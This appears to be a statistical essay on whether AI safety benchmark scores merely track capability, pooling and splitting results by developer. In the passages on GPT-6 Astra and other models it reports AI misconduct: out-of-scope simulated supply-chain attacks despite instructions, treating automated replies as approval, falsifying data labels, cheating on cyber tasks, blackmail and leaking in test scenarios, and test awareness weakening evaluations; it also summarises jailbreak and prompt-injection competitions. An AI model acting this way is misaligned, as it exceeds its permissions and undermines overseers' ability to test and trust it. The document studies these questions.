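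| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | – | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.141 | 0.332 |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | 0.308 | −0.373 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.792 | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.483 | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.656 | −0.668 |
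| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.925 | −0.875 |

QuALITY is in a table of safety benchmarks because researchers have used it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The WMDP figure is almost bound to be negative, because a model scores well on it by answering questions on hazardous biology wrongly, and more capable models answer more questions correctly.

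Two benchmarks on the same subject can correlate very differently with capability. Scores on BBQ questions that contain enough information to settle the answer have a correlation of 0.768 with capability, while scores on the ambiguous questions have a correlation of −0.373. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the easier, unambiguous questions as a safety measure. They find a similar split in measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, has a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy among the chat models because accuracy is part of its formula. With that part removed, the correlation is 0.201.

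The low correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about −0.07 to +0.64. That range is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 26 models were unrelated, and eight of the chat models are different sizes of Qwen1.5.

None of these correlations is adjusted for developer or release date. Ren and colleagues chose a varied panel so that no single architecture would dominate, but this does not control for either variable. They also left closed models out of the main analysis, partly because some of the tests need probabilities that are hard to get from those models. The panel therefore contains no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and provides little evidence about how safety varies with capability among the companies with the largest safety teams.

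### Did the safety work come with the capability?

The reader who asked about averages also objected, more seriously, that the correlation may reflect how companies have behaved so far more than the benchmark itself, because more capable models tend to come out later and with more safety work. For instance, if developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive without any change to its questions. The reader added that anyone who wanted a benchmark to look independent of capability could pick models with enough safety work to bring the correlation down.

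The choice of models affects the measured correlation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment with 21 models and −0.16 after the panel grew to 40, although the interval around the second figure included the first.

The author who replied agreed with much of this. The author wrote that correlations depend on the set of models, and that the team did not claim they would persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. The author described the correlations as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow, and thought the method makes most sense among models built with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. This is a substantial concession, because a correlation within one family is close to a within-developer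 correlation, while the paper's headline figures pool eight developers.

Developers do most of their safety training after the base model is finished, so this training can't explain a correlation among base models. (Base models aren't wholly free of safety work, since developers can filter dangerous or abusive text out of the training data.) QuALITY, ETHICS and MT-Bench all have high correlations among base models too. The objection looks weak for these benchmarks, since it is hard to see why safety work would make a model better at understanding a long story.

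Jailbreaks give stronger support to the reader's main point, that what developers do to their models can change a capability correlation a lot. The correlation is −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. The two sets contain nearly the same developers and sizes, so a different choice of companies can't account for most of the change. Weak base models probably do well on this test because they can't write a usable answer to a harmful request, while stronger ones can. Further training teaches chat models to refuse, which weakens the correlation. Some smaller correlations change sign between base and chat models. The one for BBQ Ambiguous goes from positive to negative, and the one for a test of stereotyped sentences goes from −0.32 to +0.29. With dozens of benchmarks and fewer than 30 models, some of these smaller changes are probably chance.

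A better defence than the one in the reply is that Ren and colleagues ask only whether a benchmark follows the default trend, which requires no causal claim. Suppose that MT-Bench scores rise with capability only because rich companies both build more capable models and polish them more. A more capable model with a higher MT-Bench score would still be doing only what the trend predicts. To show distinct progress on safety, it would have to score above other models of the same capability, whatever the reason for the trend.

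This works as a defence of the correlations, but Ren and colleagues also suggest that safety researchers move away from properties that correlate highly with capability, since these will probably improve anyway as models scale. They add that developers can raise scores on many of the benchmarks just by increasing capability or compute. Both are causal claims. If scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had risen because people worked on truthfulness, then telling those people to work on something else could stop the rise. The advice therefore depends on whether the default trend already includes the effects of the safety work that would be redirected. The trend probably does include them for chat models' resistance to jailbreaks, but mostly doesn't for QuALITY.

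### Robustness and developer effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their robustness against attacks. It finds an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.097, meaning that a linear fit on one score accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. The institute describes this as minimal correlation and concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards appears to depend mostly on the effort and resources that went into developing, testing and deploying them.

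An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 in size, which sounds larger than minimal. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the institute and the security company Gray Swan AI, describes the competition that supplied the attack data. It reports a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and attack success, which implies that the more capable models were somewhat more robust. With around 20 models, a correlation of +0.31 between capability and robustness is compatible with anything from about −0.15 to +0.66, so the data can't exclude either a fairly strong relationship or none.

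The three jailbreak tests in *Safetywashing* gave correlations with capability between −0.28 and −0.43 among chat models. More capable models were slightly less robust in this 2024 panel and slightly more robust in the 2025 panel, and both teams call the relationship weak. Developer-level confounding could explain the change of sign, because the 2025 panel includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have the money to develop both capability and defences, while the 2024 panel has only models with downloadable weights. But the tests also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

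The competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models from eight developers to break rules in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust. The researchers note the overall correlation between capability and robustness, but they argue that it isn't consistent by comparing models from one developer, OpenAI. o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capability but differ substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but not correspondingly more robust. The researchers also plotted robustness against release date and found a similar pattern, with limited progress over time.

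These pairs are useful because they hold the developer constant, but they are weak evidence. A correlation of 0.31 is compatible with many pairs that don't follow the trend. The first pair shows that something besides capability matters, which is uncontroversial. The second is more relevant to whether capability itself helps, but it is a single pair of models with different release dates. Models from the same provider also tended to have similar weaknesses in the competition, so the 22 models provide fewer than 22 independent observations.

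The institute can't correlate effort with robustness, as it does capability, to support its claim about effort, because its discussion of safeguards includes no measure of developer effort, such as staff numbers, spending or hours of testing. The low R² for capability doesn't establish the claim either. Capability leaves about 90% of the variation in robustness unexplained, and effort is only one of the things that could explain it, along with differences in training data and measurement error.

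The institute also has evidence from two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's protections against biological misuse and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. In the meantime, several companies had added new layers of safeguards, including safety training and real-time monitoring. This fits the claim about effort, but the two systems could also differ in capability and developer. The institute found large differences between recent systems from different providers as well. That comparison mostly avoids the problem of different release dates, but any other difference between the companies could affect the result.

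A comparison within one model is more convincing. The institute's experts needed much longer to get past a model's protections against biological misuse than its protections against other misuse. General capability can't explain the difference, because the model is the same in both cases. Developers' specific defences against biological misuse probably explain much of it, although the institute points out that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend. The ease of altering open-weight models is further evidence that capability alone doesn't prevent misuse, since anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its refusal training, however capable it is.

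Effort clearly can change robustness a great deal, but it is harder to say whether it accounts for most of the difference between developers. The institute tests systems in partnership with the companies that make them and may know far more about their defences than it can publish, but readers have to take its claim about effort on trust. If the claim is right, the R² also becomes harder to interpret. When effort has a large effect on safety, the omitted-variable formula implies that even a slight tendency for effort to rise with capability would noticeably change the pooled slope. A weak positive correlation could then mean that capability has no effect on robustness, or that capability makes models easier to attack and richer companies compensate with more effort.

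### Pooled results since then

Gray Swan's next competition had a similar result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested 13 models in 41 scenarios where an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads for its user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for the highly capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues report only a weak correlation between capability and robustness.

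Some of the 17-fold gap may come from the test conditions. The organisers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning to be fair to those that lack it, but left it on for three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could also choose which models to attack, though they saw only anonymous names. The figures are no longer the latest, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

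*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose harmful actions in simulated tasks. The correlation between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) was about 0.10. The paper concludes from this that making models more capable does not inherently make them safer. A pooled correlation near zero isn't enough to support that conclusion, because differences between developers could cancel out a positive effect within each developer.

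*PropensityBench* measures capability with LMArena ratings, which also makes comparing these studies a little awkward. Ren and colleagues tested the same ratings, from Chatbot Arena, as a safety benchmark that measures how well models satisfy human preferences, and found that they mostly followed capability. GPQA was also a safety benchmark in *Safetywashing*, where its correlation with capability was 0.777, but the institute uses it to measure capability. This gives some support to Ren and colleagues' view that such safety benchmarks measure capability.

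*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the *Safetywashing* data and code to compare nine safety benchmarks whose scores don't follow capability. Many of them correlate very little with one another, and only the three jailbreak tests are clearly correlated. Removing capability from a set of safety benchmarks therefore doesn't leave a single safety trait, and a weak correlation between capability and one trait is poor evidence about another trait.

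### When a pooled correlation rules out a reversal

Researchers can use a pooled correlation to predict safety from capability, and sometimes to rule out a Simpson's reversal. A reversal is arithmetically impossible if the correlation is strong enough and enough of the variation in capability lies within developers.

Ren and colleagues publish capability scores for all 26 of their chat models. If the models are ranked by these scores, about 40% of the variation in rank is between the eight developers and 60% is within them. The within-developer share is high because the panel includes many sizes of the same models. Qwen1.5 alone accounts for about two fifths of that share.

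In Robinson's equation, if capability and safety were unrelated or negatively related within developers, the within-developer term would be zero or negative, so the pooled correlation could not exceed the between-developer term. That term is largest when developers' average capability and average safety have a perfect positive correlation and all the variation in safety lies between developers. It then equals the square root of the share of variance in capability that lies between developers, √0.395, or 0.63.

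MT-Bench's pooled correlation is 0.787, so its average within-developer correlation must be positive. The lowest value that fits the equation is

√(0.787² − 0.395) / √0.605 = 0.61

where 0.605 is the within share. The same calculation gives at least 0.81 for QuALITY. For WMDP's biosecurity questions the within-developer correlation must be −0.78 or lower, and for sycophancy −0.29 or lower.

| Benchmark | Pooled correlation | Within-developer correlation |
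|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 0.888 | At least 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | 0.787 | At least 0.61 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | Could have either sign |
| Human Jailbreaks | −0.314 | Could have either sign |
| Sycophancy | −0.668 | At most −0.29 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | −0.875 | At most −0.78 |

These limits apply to an average over developers, with ranks taken across the whole panel, so a single developer can still differ. But a strict reversal requires every developer to go against the pooled trend, which is impossible if the average has the same sign as that trend. The limits don't show that capability caused the pattern, since release date varies even among one developer's models. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B has nearly the same capability score as Llama-2 70B, an older model almost nine times its size.

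Squaring the limit shows that a reversal is impossible when the pooled R² exceeds the share of capability variation that lies between developers. MT-Bench meets this condition, with an R² of 0.62 and a between-developer share of 0.40. In the nine-model example, the pooled R² is 0.64 and the between-developer share is 0.90, so a reversal is possible, and one does occur.

An R² of 0.097 would rule out a reversal only if less than 9.7% of the variation in capability lay between developers. This is very unlikely in a panel like the 2025 competition's. Assigning 22 models to eight developers at random would put about a third of the variation between developers on average. For the 2026 competition's 13 models from nine developers, the figure would be about two thirds, so even a fairly strong pooled correlation of 0.80 (an R² of 0.64) would not rule out a reversal.

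## Studies of one developer's models

A researcher can keep differences between developers out of a comparison by studying one developer's models at a time. These may be models of different sizes that were released together and share most of their data and training methods, or successive releases, which usually differ in capability, data, safety effort and date.

OpenAI's early language models include both. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied ten of them. (A model's size is its number of parameters, another word for weights.)

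| Models | Released | Parameters | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada, babbage, curie, davinci | 2020 | 350 million to 175 billion | Size |
| text-davinci-001, 002, 003 | 2021–2022 | 175 billion | Training to follow instructions |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, two versions of GPT-4 | 2022–2023 | Not officially disclosed | Possibly everything |

OpenAI trained all four GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, so a difference in behavior between ada and the larger davinci probably comes from size, or from the extra computation that a larger model needs. A difference between text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 could come from size, data, a new training method or more safety work, and the scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

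A size ladder therefore comes close to measuring *b* in the omitted-variable formula, the effect of capability with safety effort held constant. This assumes that the developer gave every size the same safety training, which is most plausible for base models. The result also applies only to one training recipe, and the effect may have a different sign under the developer's next recipe. Comparing successive releases instead measures how safety changes when a company builds its next model in its usual way, including its safety work.

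Even models in the same series may differ in more than size. Meta trained the two smaller models in its first LLaMA series on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion.

### Truthfulness and size in 2021

Truthfulness is the best-known example of a safety trait that got worse with size. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tested several model sizes from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J (a variant of GPT-3 with different training data), and UnifiedQA, which was trained specifically to answer questions.

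The larger models in a family were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J, for example, was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. The largest GPT-3 scored best, answering 58% of questions truthfully when its prompt encouraged truthfulness, compared with 94% for a human. Lin and colleagues attribute many of the errors to imitation. A model that learns to predict human writing learns people's mistakes as well as their knowledge, and a larger model learns both better. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

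The smallest model's reply counts as truthful because the benchmark requires only that a model avoid asserting anything false. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score, so small models might do well just because they say little. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, which measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers, so evasive replies can't raise the score. Larger models did worse on this version too. GPT-Neo/J with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than the version with 125 million.

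The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Lin and colleagues tested their first batch on the largest GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently got right. The 437 that remained became part of the final set of 817. Suppose two equally truthful models each answer half of a set of questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Removing every question that one model gets right would reduce its score to zero, while the other would still score 50%. The same kind of filtering could make the largest GPT-3 look less truthful than the smaller versions.

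The filtering probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since GPT-Neo/J shows a similar one and played no part in it. GPT-Neo/J isn't a fully independent check, because its training data resembles GPT-3's and the two will get some of the same questions wrong. In a more convincing test, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models in every family answered these questions more truthfully. Greater size seems to have reduced truthfulness mainly on questions that had a popular misconception to repeat. Lin and colleagues could not exclude subtler weaknesses in how models understood the questions, but the decline was probably real, if somewhat exaggerated by the filtering.

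### Why the later result is not a Simpson's reversal

*Safetywashing* reports a strong positive correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores, at 0.812 among the chat models and 0.697 among the base models. Truthfulness therefore rises across this mixed panel, whereas it fell within each family in the 2021 result. Together, the two findings don't establish a Simpson's reversal, because they come from different sets of models and a reversal needs both signs in the same set.

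The chat panel can't contain a reversal at all. About 40% of the variation in its capability ranks lies between developers, so the limit that applied to MT-Bench applies here too. The average within-developer correlation must be at least

√(0.812² − 0.395) / √0.605 = 0.66

so truthfulness rose with capability inside the later developers as well, on average. Among the base models, a reversal is impossible if less than 49% (0.697²) of the variation lies between developers. That is likely, because the base panel has nearly the same developers and sizes. Someone who pooled the 2021 families with the later ones would find truthfulness falling in some groups and rising in others, which is the mixed-signs case.

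The relationship within a model family therefore seems to have changed sign between 2021 and 2024. Several explanations are possible, and each could be tested in a different way.

| What may have changed | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Training after the base model | Scores for the base and chat versions of the same models |
| The range of capability | One recipe trained at sizes from very small to very large |
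| The training text | New questions on misconceptions, written after training ended |
| The scoring | The 2021 models' results under the later scoring rule |

Post-training can't be the main reason, since the correlation is already 0.697 in base models. But it may have made the relationship steeper, because Ren and colleagues report a slope of 38.2 for chat models and 30.8 for base models.

The trend in truthfulness could plausibly depend on the range of capability studied. A very small model has learned few popular myths, a larger one has learned the myths, and a still larger one may also have learned that they are false. Truthfulness would then fall and later rise as a single developer's models grew. Lin and colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would improve its score dramatically, and expected more from combining size with further training. But later developers also trained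 on more and different text, some of it published after the benchmark, so their training data may have included the questions together with the correct answers.

The scoring also differs. Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version called MC1, which gives credit only when a model ranks the single correct answer first. In 2021, Lin and colleagues relied mainly on people judging written answers. The difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the whole change, because Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice results also got worse as models got larger.

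The quickest check would be to correlate TruthfulQA scores with size among the eight Qwen1.5 chat models in the later panel. One developer made all eight in a range of sizes, so a positive correlation would show that the effect of size itself has reversed, at least for that training recipe.

Other traits related to honesty may not have followed the same trend. In the same chat panel, sycophancy within developers got worse on average as capability increased, even though the models got better at rejecting common misconceptions.

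### Models that stop declining to answer

Zhou and colleagues found another trait that can worsen as capability improves. Besides the ten OpenAI models, they tested ten LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, a family built by the open research collaboration BigScience. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (a refusal or text that doesn't answer the question).

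Separating wrong answers from avoidance matters because a model can become more accurate and still mislead its users more often. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Incorrect share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Larger | 50% | 10% | 40% | 80% |

The larger model gives more than twice as many correct answers, but also twice as many wrong ones. It is safer if safety means accuracy, but less safe if safety means prudence, Zhou and colleagues' term for the share of answers that are either correct or avoidant. Prudence falls from 80% to 60%.

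The real models changed in a similar way. Accuracy rose with training compute. The share of wrong answers also rose considerably among models without instruction training, and it did not fall among models with it. Zhou and colleagues also compared six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models with versions that had been given instruction training on top of the same original training. The instruction-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Size was therefore not the only cause of the decline in avoidance, and a comparison of successive releases would have mixed the effects of size and instruction training.

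That mixture is visible in OpenAI's series. Avoidance dropped sharply between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, increased slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4.

Not all of the fall in avoidance was a loss of caution, because the models without instruction training often avoided a question by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer, as the smallest GPT-3 did with the mirror. Models with instruction training more often said that they didn't know, which is an improvement, but they did so inconsistently and not often enough to offset the overall fall in avoidance. In a separate experiment, people checking the models' answers frequently accepted wrong ones, so users could not be relied on to catch the extra errors.

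Zhou and colleagues observed the same broad pattern in all three families, so their study does not show a Simpson's reversal. The opposite signs come from measuring two different outcomes, accuracy and prudence, on the same models. The study covers models from 2020 to 2023 and leaves out those that use tools or reason at length before answering, which may behave differently.

### Three tiers of GPT-5.6

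More recent evidence comes from the three tiers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI compares them in simulated workplaces where the instructions are ambiguous and a model can easily do harm by accident, for example by making an unauthorised payment or leaking data. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. The card also includes scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical work, and these give a rough ranking of the tiers by capability.

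| Model | HealthBench Professional | Misaligned outcomes | With confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Among the GPT-5.6 models, safety does not consistently rise or fall with capability. Terra, the middle tier, does best in both columns. Sol is slightly safer than Luna without the policy and slightly less safe with it. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of models that differ only in size, because OpenAI doesn't state in its comparison how large the models are or whether they had the same safety training.

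Without the policy, the rate for Astra, the next release, is 15.4 points lower than Sol's, while Sol's is only 0.9 points lower than Luna's. Yet Astra leads Sol by less on the medical test (4.2 points) than Sol leads Luna (4.8). If that test were a good measure of general capability, most of Astra's improvement would have to come from something else, and the obvious candidate would be OpenAI's changes to alignment training.

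One medical test is a poor measure of general capability, though. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a simulated, well-defended company network that the UK AI Security Institute built to test models. GPT-6 Astra took control of its target in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The gap between the two is very large by this measure, so a large change in capability could still explain the difference in safety.

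### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test on 28 September 2026 in which Astra carried out more simulated supply-chain attacks than Sol. The attacks targeted software outside the difficult security exercises the models were working on. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, and no real systems were at risk.

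Other tests of the two models mostly have the opposite result. The card reports all of the following except the institute's figures.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing an out-of-scope attack in simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Serious misalignment flags on replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Misaligned outcomes in simulated workplaces | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
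| Falsifying data labels in a research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

A serious flag means that OpenAI's monitor found an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra on 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be correct, because a model can become more careful at ordinary work and more reckless in a security exercise. OpenAI's training also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, which may have helped more in some settings than in others.

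Even if the institute's test were the only one that mattered, two releases would be too few to establish a trend. Any two points lie on a line, so the correlation between capability and safety across two models is always +1 or −1 unless the models tie on either measure. Hundreds of runs per model make the estimate of each model's rate more precise, but the sample still contains only two releases.

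The institute also tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, which never completed an attack, so the rates rise from 0 to 6.3% to 29.2%. Two successive increases are more worrying than one, but three unrelated numbers would still be in rising order one time in six. Another AISI test found no such rise. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs on the institute's cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 475 runs and has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

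Part of the increase in the attack rate may also come from better hacking skills, because a model that tries to attack and fails gets the same score as one that never tries. Skill can't be the full explanation, since the institute found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the earlier models, not only completed attacks. Astra did often ask for permission before attacking, which neither Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated.

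The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI's card, published before the institute's post, gives a lower figure for Astra on the institute's test, 60 of 499 runs (12%), perhaps because it covers a different version of the test. The number fell to 2 of 500 when the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds. Changing the instructions therefore changed Astra's rate 30-fold, while Astra's published rate is less than five times Sol's. A comparison of releases under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

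On the replayed coding tasks, Astra showed awareness in its reasoning that it might be in a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness stated in the models' reasoning does not explain the improvement on these tasks. Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and judged that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

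In the institute's test, awareness could bias the result in the other direction. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, 29.2% would overstate how often it would attack outside one. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly said, before acting out of scope, that parts of their environment were simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a test is little protection.

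## Studies that analyse several developers separately

OpenAI's models alone can't show whether safety changes with capability in the same way at other companies. To find out, researchers need to run the same tests on several models from each of several developers and analyse each developer separately. They also need to know how much the developers differ in average capability, because pooling can reverse a trend only if those averages differ.

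### How much developers differ in capability

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what a company contributes to a model's performance from what its computing budget contributes. They gathered the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted the equation

log(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

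where *y* is a model's score after a correction for guessing, so the left side is the logarithm of its odds of answering correctly. The period term covers progress that all companies share, and takes one value for each of three release periods between late 2022 and early 2025. The developer term is a constant for each of ten major companies and for three groups of smaller ones. The residual is whatever remains, and it differs from model to model.

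Their estimate of *β* is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Depending on which models they include, the developer term accounts for 14% to 34% of the variation in performance and the residual for 32% to 47%. Compute accounts for 32% across all 809 models.

Dividing a developer's constant by *β* converts it into compute. By this measure, a small developer would have needed about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same results, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. The estimates for some of the best-known companies are very imprecise. OpenAI's factor is about 10, but a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 550.

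Models from the same company also differ a great deal. After controlling for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th. By their equation, that is about the difference between scoring 40% and 70% with the same compute. Capability therefore varies enough to study within a single developer, at least at companies that release many models.

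The between-developer share of capability that determines the pooled slope could be considerably larger than 14% to 34%. Those figures leave out differences due to compute, which the regression accounts for separately, but in a study of capability and safety, a lead that comes from buying more chips still counts as a difference between developers. Mertens and colleagues also relied on outside estimates of compute for many closed models, although their main conclusions held when they dropped those estimates, and they left out models that reason at length before answering. They did not measure safety, so their regression can't show whether its relation to capability reverses.

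Even a good capability score leaves out some differences between developers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* runs a principal component analysis on a large table of benchmark results. The first component captures about half the variance and its largest weights are all positive, so it works as a general capability score. The second component, which captures the largest share of the remaining variance, gives high scores to models that are good at agentic tasks (which require a series of actions, such as operating a computer) but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all OpenAI's.

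The second component is only borderline significant, and the analysis had to fill in many missing scores using scores from similar models. The benchmarks mostly agree, since Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. But suppose a researcher matches a Claude model with an OpenAI model on knowledge and mathematics, then tests how safely each behaves as an agent. The Claude model may still be the more skilled agent. If the two behave differently, the researcher could attribute the difference to Anthropic's safety work when it is really due to capability.

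### Forty-one models from twelve developers

*Safety, or Just Capability?* comes closest to directly testing whether the relation between capability and safety differs by developer. This is the audit of agent-safety benchmarks whose correlation weakened as its panel grew. Wang and colleagues measured capability as the average of each model's standardised scores on GPQA and MMLU, a general knowledge test. They ran both tests themselves under the same conditions for every model, so companies' own testing methods could not affect the comparison. This average had a correlation of +0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks, so it partly reflects how well models perform as agents.

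They then measured two kinds of safety. For misalignment, they put each model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded the share of 100 decisions in which it did neither. For jailbreaks, they made 50 forbidden requests using each of three published templates and scored how well the model resisted. On both measures, a higher score means a safer model.

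The panel grew in stages, and the correlation between capability and misalignment safety changed at each one.

| Models | Number | Correlation with misalignment safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel, released 2024–25 | 21 | −0.45 |
| Added in the first stage | 6 | +0.54 |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | +0.01 |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

Wang and colleagues planned the second stage after seeing the result of the first. They predicted in writing that the final correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its 95% interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell in the predicted range, but its interval, from −0.54 to +0.22, included −0.44. They acknowledge that nobody outside the team can verify when they wrote the prediction, and treat the whole analysis as exploratory.

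A change in the mix of developers could have weakened the correlation, since the original panel covered nine organisations and the final one twelve. To check this, the researchers drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel, with the same number from each organisation as in the original. The median correlation in these sets was −0.17, almost the same as in the full panel, so the new mix of developers doesn't explain the weakening by itself. The later models may differ from the earlier ones, or the first 21 may have been unusual by chance.

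The correlation for jailbreaks instead rose, from +0.08 among the first 21 models to +0.34 among 41, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.60. One of the 41 was excluded from the misalignment results because too many of its answers were cut short. In the pooled data, more capable models were somewhat better at resisting jailbreaks and, if anything, slightly more likely to blackmail or leak.

### Opposite signs at different companies

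Six of the twelve organisations had at least four models in the panel, and Wang and colleagues calculated a separate rank correlation for each.

| Developer | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
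| Average, weighted by number of models | −0.14 | +0.26 | 30 |
| All models pooled | −0.16 | +0.34 | 40 or 41 |

Both columns show mixed signs across developers, not a Simpson's reversal. The pooled correlation for misalignment safety is negative, so a reversal would require a positive correlation at every developer, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have one. The pooled correlation for jailbreak safety is positive, so a reversal would require a negative correlation at every developer, but three of the six have a positive one.

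The averages also have the same signs as the pooled correlations and are close to them in size, so pooling the developers seems to have distorted the average relationship very little. But the average describes hardly any of the companies. Using the −0.14 to predict how misalignment changes with capability would give the wrong direction for Anthropic and greatly underestimate the trend for Mistral.

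The misalignment average is also sensitive to which developers are included. It would be −0.41 without OpenAI and +0.01 without Qwen. The jailbreak average varies less, staying between +0.12 and +0.36 whichever developer is left out.

Each developer's correlation is based on very few models. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, of which one gives a correlation of +1 and one gives −1. If capability and safety were unrelated, a perfect correlation in either direction would therefore occur 2 times in 24, a two-sided *p* of 0.083. Mistral's −1.00 is the most extreme result four models can produce, but it is not significant at the usual 5% level. Qwen's −0.90 with five models has the same *p*, and no other correlation in the table has a smaller one.

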